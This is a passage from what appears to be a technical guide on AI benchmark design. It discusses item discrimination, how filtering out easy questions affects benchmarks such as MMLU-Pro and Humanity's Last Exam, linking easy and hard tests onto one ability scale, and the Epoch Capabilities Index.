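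Most predictions were almost unrelated to the measured values. The median rank correlation across the 168 combinations of model and prompt was −0.035, and the highest was 0.152. When the researchers compared only items for the same level of English, the median was 0.012 and the highest was 0.172. The highest values are probably slightly inflated, since they are the best of 168 attempts.

Some models' predictions of discrimination may have reflected difficulty instead. The 19 models whose predictions correlated negatively with the measured values tended to predict higher discrimination for longer passages and harder items. But harder items discriminated less well among the students, with a correlation of −0.37 between difficulty and discrimination.

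Giving three of the models examples with measured values raised the correlation to as much as 0.296 across all the items, but to no more than 0.057 within a level. The examples seem to have taught the models the usual range of values at each level, which doesn't help anyone choose between two items for the same students.

Chen and colleagues got a better result by having the language models answer the questions than by asking for a prediction. They treated each combination of model and prompt as a student and calculated item-rest correlations from the answers. Within levels, these correlated at 0.231 with the values for real students, which is still too weak for calibrating a test.

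This is a good reason to pilot items rather than judge them from their text, but it doesn't show whether language models can predict which items will separate AI models. Discrimination depends on the pool of test-takers, and these values describe people learning English. A language model might be better or worse at predicting what confuses other language models. Researchers could test this by asking language models to predict the discrimination of items in a large archive of AI models' answers. Until someone shows that such predictions work, running a sample of models on the items is safer, and it is much easier than recruiting students.

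### What difficulty filtering removes

Many benchmark makers run models on candidate items but use the results only to discard the easy ones. For *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave MMLU's questions to eight models with 6 to 13 billion parameters and dropped the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly. They also added new questions and more answer options. The gap between two of the best models of the time, GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo, grew from about 1 point on MMLU to 9 on MMLU-Pro.

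*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter filter. Contributors submitted each question to several frontier models, and it went on to expert review only if the models couldn't solve it or, for multiple-choice questions, if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed.

Filters like these remove the items that separate small models. Suppose the makers of the even benchmark, one of the three 100-item tests compared earlier, apply MMLU-Pro's rule using eight models with an ability of −1. This example ignores guessing.

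| Difficulty of the item | Chance that the filter drops it |
|---|---|
| −2 | 99% |
| −1 | 36% |
| 0 | 0.1% |

About a third of the items would disappear. The standard error for a model with an ability of 2 would stay at 0.18, but for a model with an ability of −2 it would rise from 0.18 to about 0.42. The benchmark would need roughly five times as many items to restore the lost precision.

MMLU-Pro is large enough to separate small models despite this loss. Gemma-2B scored 15.9% on it, Mistral-7B 30.9% and Gemma-7B 33.7%, and these gaps are much larger than sampling noise. A filtered benchmark with a few hundred questions might well fail to separate Mistral-7B from Gemma-7B.

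Filtering also raises the share of faulty items (see the section on wrong answer keys), and the risk grows with the share of items discarded. *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images, removed every question that any of four models solved, which cut 68,214 questions to 3,466. If 1% of the original questions had wrong keys and all of those survived, they would make up about 20% of the final benchmark. The makers tried to prevent this by checking the questions by hand and taking the answers from the original exams.

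The rule for multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam is particularly risky because a model can score below chance when the answer key is wrong, as well as when a wrong option is tempting. In MMLU-Pro, expert reviewers found 350 wrong answers among the questions taken from MMLU. Measuring how much the filter contributed to that number would require a comparison with the discarded questions.

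A filter can also put the models used for filtering at a disadvantage. Suppose models A and B each solve 600 of 1,000 candidate items. They solve 500 of the same items, each solves another 100 that the other fails, and both fail the remaining 300. If the benchmark's makers keep only the 400 items that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 25%, although they did equally well on the full set. Running A again would raise its score only to the extent that its answers vary between runs.

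*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found this effect with 18 language models of that period. Filtering lowered scores most for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter. The choice of filter model also changed how the models ranked, particularly when the filter was strong. People tended to disagree about the labels of the items that survived filtering. Today's models are very different, but the mechanism doesn't depend on how old the models are.

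It is harder to tell whether Humanity's Last Exam put the models used to filter its questions at a disadvantage. Phan and colleagues say low scores are "partially by design". GPT-4o, one of the filter models, scored 2.7%, but Grok 2, which took no part in the filtering, scored only 3.0%. Measuring any handicap would require knowing how both models would have scored on the unfiltered questions. The filter models scored above zero partly because they sometimes guess correctly on a second attempt. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

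Other benchmark makers use models' answers more carefully. *ARCH-B* (2026), an image-based benchmark about architecture, kept 1,013 of 2,200 candidate questions for manual review because at most two of four models solved them. Of these, 866 had been solved by one or two models, so most of the pool could separate the four models. No model had solved the other 147, and the makers recognised that such questions might be hard, ambiguous or invalid. *LIME* (2024) dropped questions that at least six of ten models solved, but had GPT-4V and then people check the questions that no model solved.

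Items can also be filtered by comparing a strong model with a weak one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) keeps a training question if the strong model's success rate is at least 12.5 percentage points higher than the weak model's, or if the weak model never succeeds. The report often attributes cases where the weak model does better to a plausible but incorrect answer key. In a benchmark, this rule would favour items on which stronger models do better. But it would exaggerate the gap between the two models used for filtering, and its second condition would also keep questions that neither model can solve.

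A benchmark meant to rank small models as well as frontier ones should remove only some of the easy items. It also helps to filter items using models that won't appear in the ranking, preferably from several developers.

### Linking easy and hard tests

A small model and a frontier model can share a scale even if they never take the same test. Linking requires some overlap between the tests, either in the models that take them or in the items they contain.

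Suppose a small model takes only an easy benchmark, a frontier model takes only a hard one, and a mid-sized model takes both. Each benchmark has a single difficulty, D, and each model has an ability, C. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, then

ln( score ÷ (1 − score) ) = C − D

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | – | 0 |
| Mid-sized | 88% | 27% | 2 |
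| Frontier | – | 73% | 4 |

The zero point is arbitrary, so let the easy benchmark's difficulty be 0. The small model's score of 50% then puts its ability at 0, and the mid-sized model's 88% puts its ability at 2. The mid-sized model scores 27% on the hard benchmark, so its ability is 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty, which must be 3. The frontier model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, so its ability is 1 unit above that difficulty, at 4.

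The link also predicts the two missing scores. The frontier model should get about 98% on the easy benchmark, and the small model about 5% on the hard one.

The distance between the small and frontier models depends entirely on the mid-sized model. If each benchmark has 100 equally difficult items, the standard error of that distance is about 0.49. Using ten mid-sized models of the same ability instead of one would reduce the standard error to about 0.32.

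The linking models should score well away from the floor and the ceiling on both tests. If the mid-sized model had scored near the ceiling on the easy benchmark, the difference between 98% and 99% would have changed the frontier model's estimated ability by 0.7 units.

One linking model is also not enough to estimate the slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2 instead of 1, the same scores would imply a difficulty of 2.5 for that benchmark and an ability of 3 instead of 4 for the frontier model. A second linking model could show which slope is right. If it has an ability of 3 on the easy benchmark, it should score 50% on the hard one if the slope is 1, but 73% if the slope is 2.

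Shared items can link the two tests in a similar way. Suppose a set of items has an average difficulty of 1 when calibrated with the easy test and −2 when calibrated with the hard test. If the two scales have units of the same size, adding 3 to every ability and difficulty from the hard test puts both tests on one scale. The shared items need to be informative about both pools of models, so their difficulty should lie between that of the two tests.

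### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 benchmarks in this way, from old tests such as HellaSwag to FrontierMath. They used the two-parameter model with whole benchmarks in place of items, so each benchmark has its own slope, α:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A program started with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them all to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

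The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues fixed them by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 had an ability of 1.60, GPT-4o-mini 1.66 and GPT-5 2.65.

They included only models with scores on more than three benchmarks, so that the benchmarks would have enough models in common. Relaxing this rule barely changed most estimates but produced more outliers. The rule doesn't guarantee a strong link between any two benchmarks, because it applies to each model separately. If the small models were all scored on one group of benchmarks and the frontier models on another, every model could meet the minimum and the two groups of benchmarks would still have no models in common.

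The scale was weakest at the top because few models scored well on the newest and hardest benchmarks. Most of the data on them therefore came from the flat part of the curve, where a large difference in difficulty hardly changes the score. Ho and colleagues think they somewhat overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks.

Epoch AI uses the same formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index now comes from a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each ability, difficulty and slope. The fit also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others.

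The overlap rule has also become stricter. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index. Scores outside that range no longer help it qualify, but they still count if it qualifies in other ways. A small model that has taken only today's hardest tests would be left out.

Epoch AI illustrates the effect of the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
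|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an ability of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an ability of 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at an ability of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Increase in ability needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 points | about 13 points |

WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, can distinguish models over a much wider range of ability than ARC-AGI can. ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty more sharply, but models outgrow it sooner.

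Unlike the slope of a single item, a benchmark's slope depends largely on how widely its items are spread in difficulty, so a benchmark with a shallow slope may still have excellent items. If a benchmark has 100 items with a slope of 2 and the same difficulty, its score also rises with a slope of 2. If the difficulties are instead spread evenly from −3 to 3, the score rises with a slope of only about 0.7 in the middle, even though each item still has a slope of 2.

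Fitting whole benchmarks instead of items has other drawbacks. It can't reveal a wrong answer key or show which items separate the frontier models. Ho and colleagues also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, even though the answers would be the same. In their version, a score from 30 questions counts as much as one from 12,000.

They accepted these drawbacks because many benchmarks publish only average scores. An item-level fit would have excluded those benchmarks, and with them many of the links between old and new models. For a new benchmark, whose makers have the item-level results, an item-level fit is usually the better choice.

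The index is also less suited to small models than to frontier ones. A member of the team explains in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that Epoch prioritises frontier models, so its coverage of smaller ones is "spottier". The formula in the original paper has no floor for guessing, so a small model that scores 25% on a four-option test by guessing would appear to have some of the ability that the test measures.

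### When one ability doesn't run through the whole range

Linking assumes that the easy and hard benchmarks measure the same ability. In the three-model example, suppose the mid-sized model is unusually weak in the hard benchmark's subject and scores 12% instead of 27%. The hard benchmark's estimated difficulty then rises from 3 to 4, which raises the frontier model's estimated ability from 4 to 5 even though its own score hasn't changed.

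More linking models with the same weakness wouldn't correct this error. They would only make the wrong answer look more precise.

There is some evidence that different benchmarks measure a common ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions that correlations are higher when the models come from a long period, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. A scale can therefore compare a small old model with a frontier model well and still be misleading about two frontier models released in the same month.

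Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large dimension in the scores and a second that was only borderline significant. The second, "Claudiness", is named after Anthropic's Claude models and combines strength at agentic tasks with weakness at vision and mathematics. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared predicted scores with actual ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the software test SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, an image-based geography test.

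The assumption fails more obviously when the ranking includes people. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, notes that most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but score near chance on graduate-level science questions. Many AI models show the opposite pattern, and no single scale can reproduce both.

The lab therefore fitted four abilities, which it named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. This version predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale. But the comparison included the human test-takers and the puzzles that suit them, so the improvement may be smaller for AI models alone.

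Estimating four abilities also takes much more data. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the program produced different estimates. The lab had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything and that new versions of a model tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently from the other six.

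The data were sparsest where a joint ranking of small and frontier models needs them. The eight benchmarks that best define legacy question answering had no results from models released after mid-2024, so the recent models' positions on that scale came from the assumptions. Running a few frontier models on these old, easy tests would do little to rank them against each other, but it would test whether the link predicts their scores correctly.

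An evaluator can also check the assumption by linking the tests several times, leaving out one developer's models each time. If the hard test's difficulty changes by more than the smallest gap that matters, the scale depends too much on which developers' models link the tests. The evaluator can also hold the difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimate the models' abilities from one subject at a time, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* does for mathematics and software engineering. A model with an overall score of 155 might then score 160 in mathematics. If such differences would change the order of two models, separate rankings by subject are more useful than a single one.
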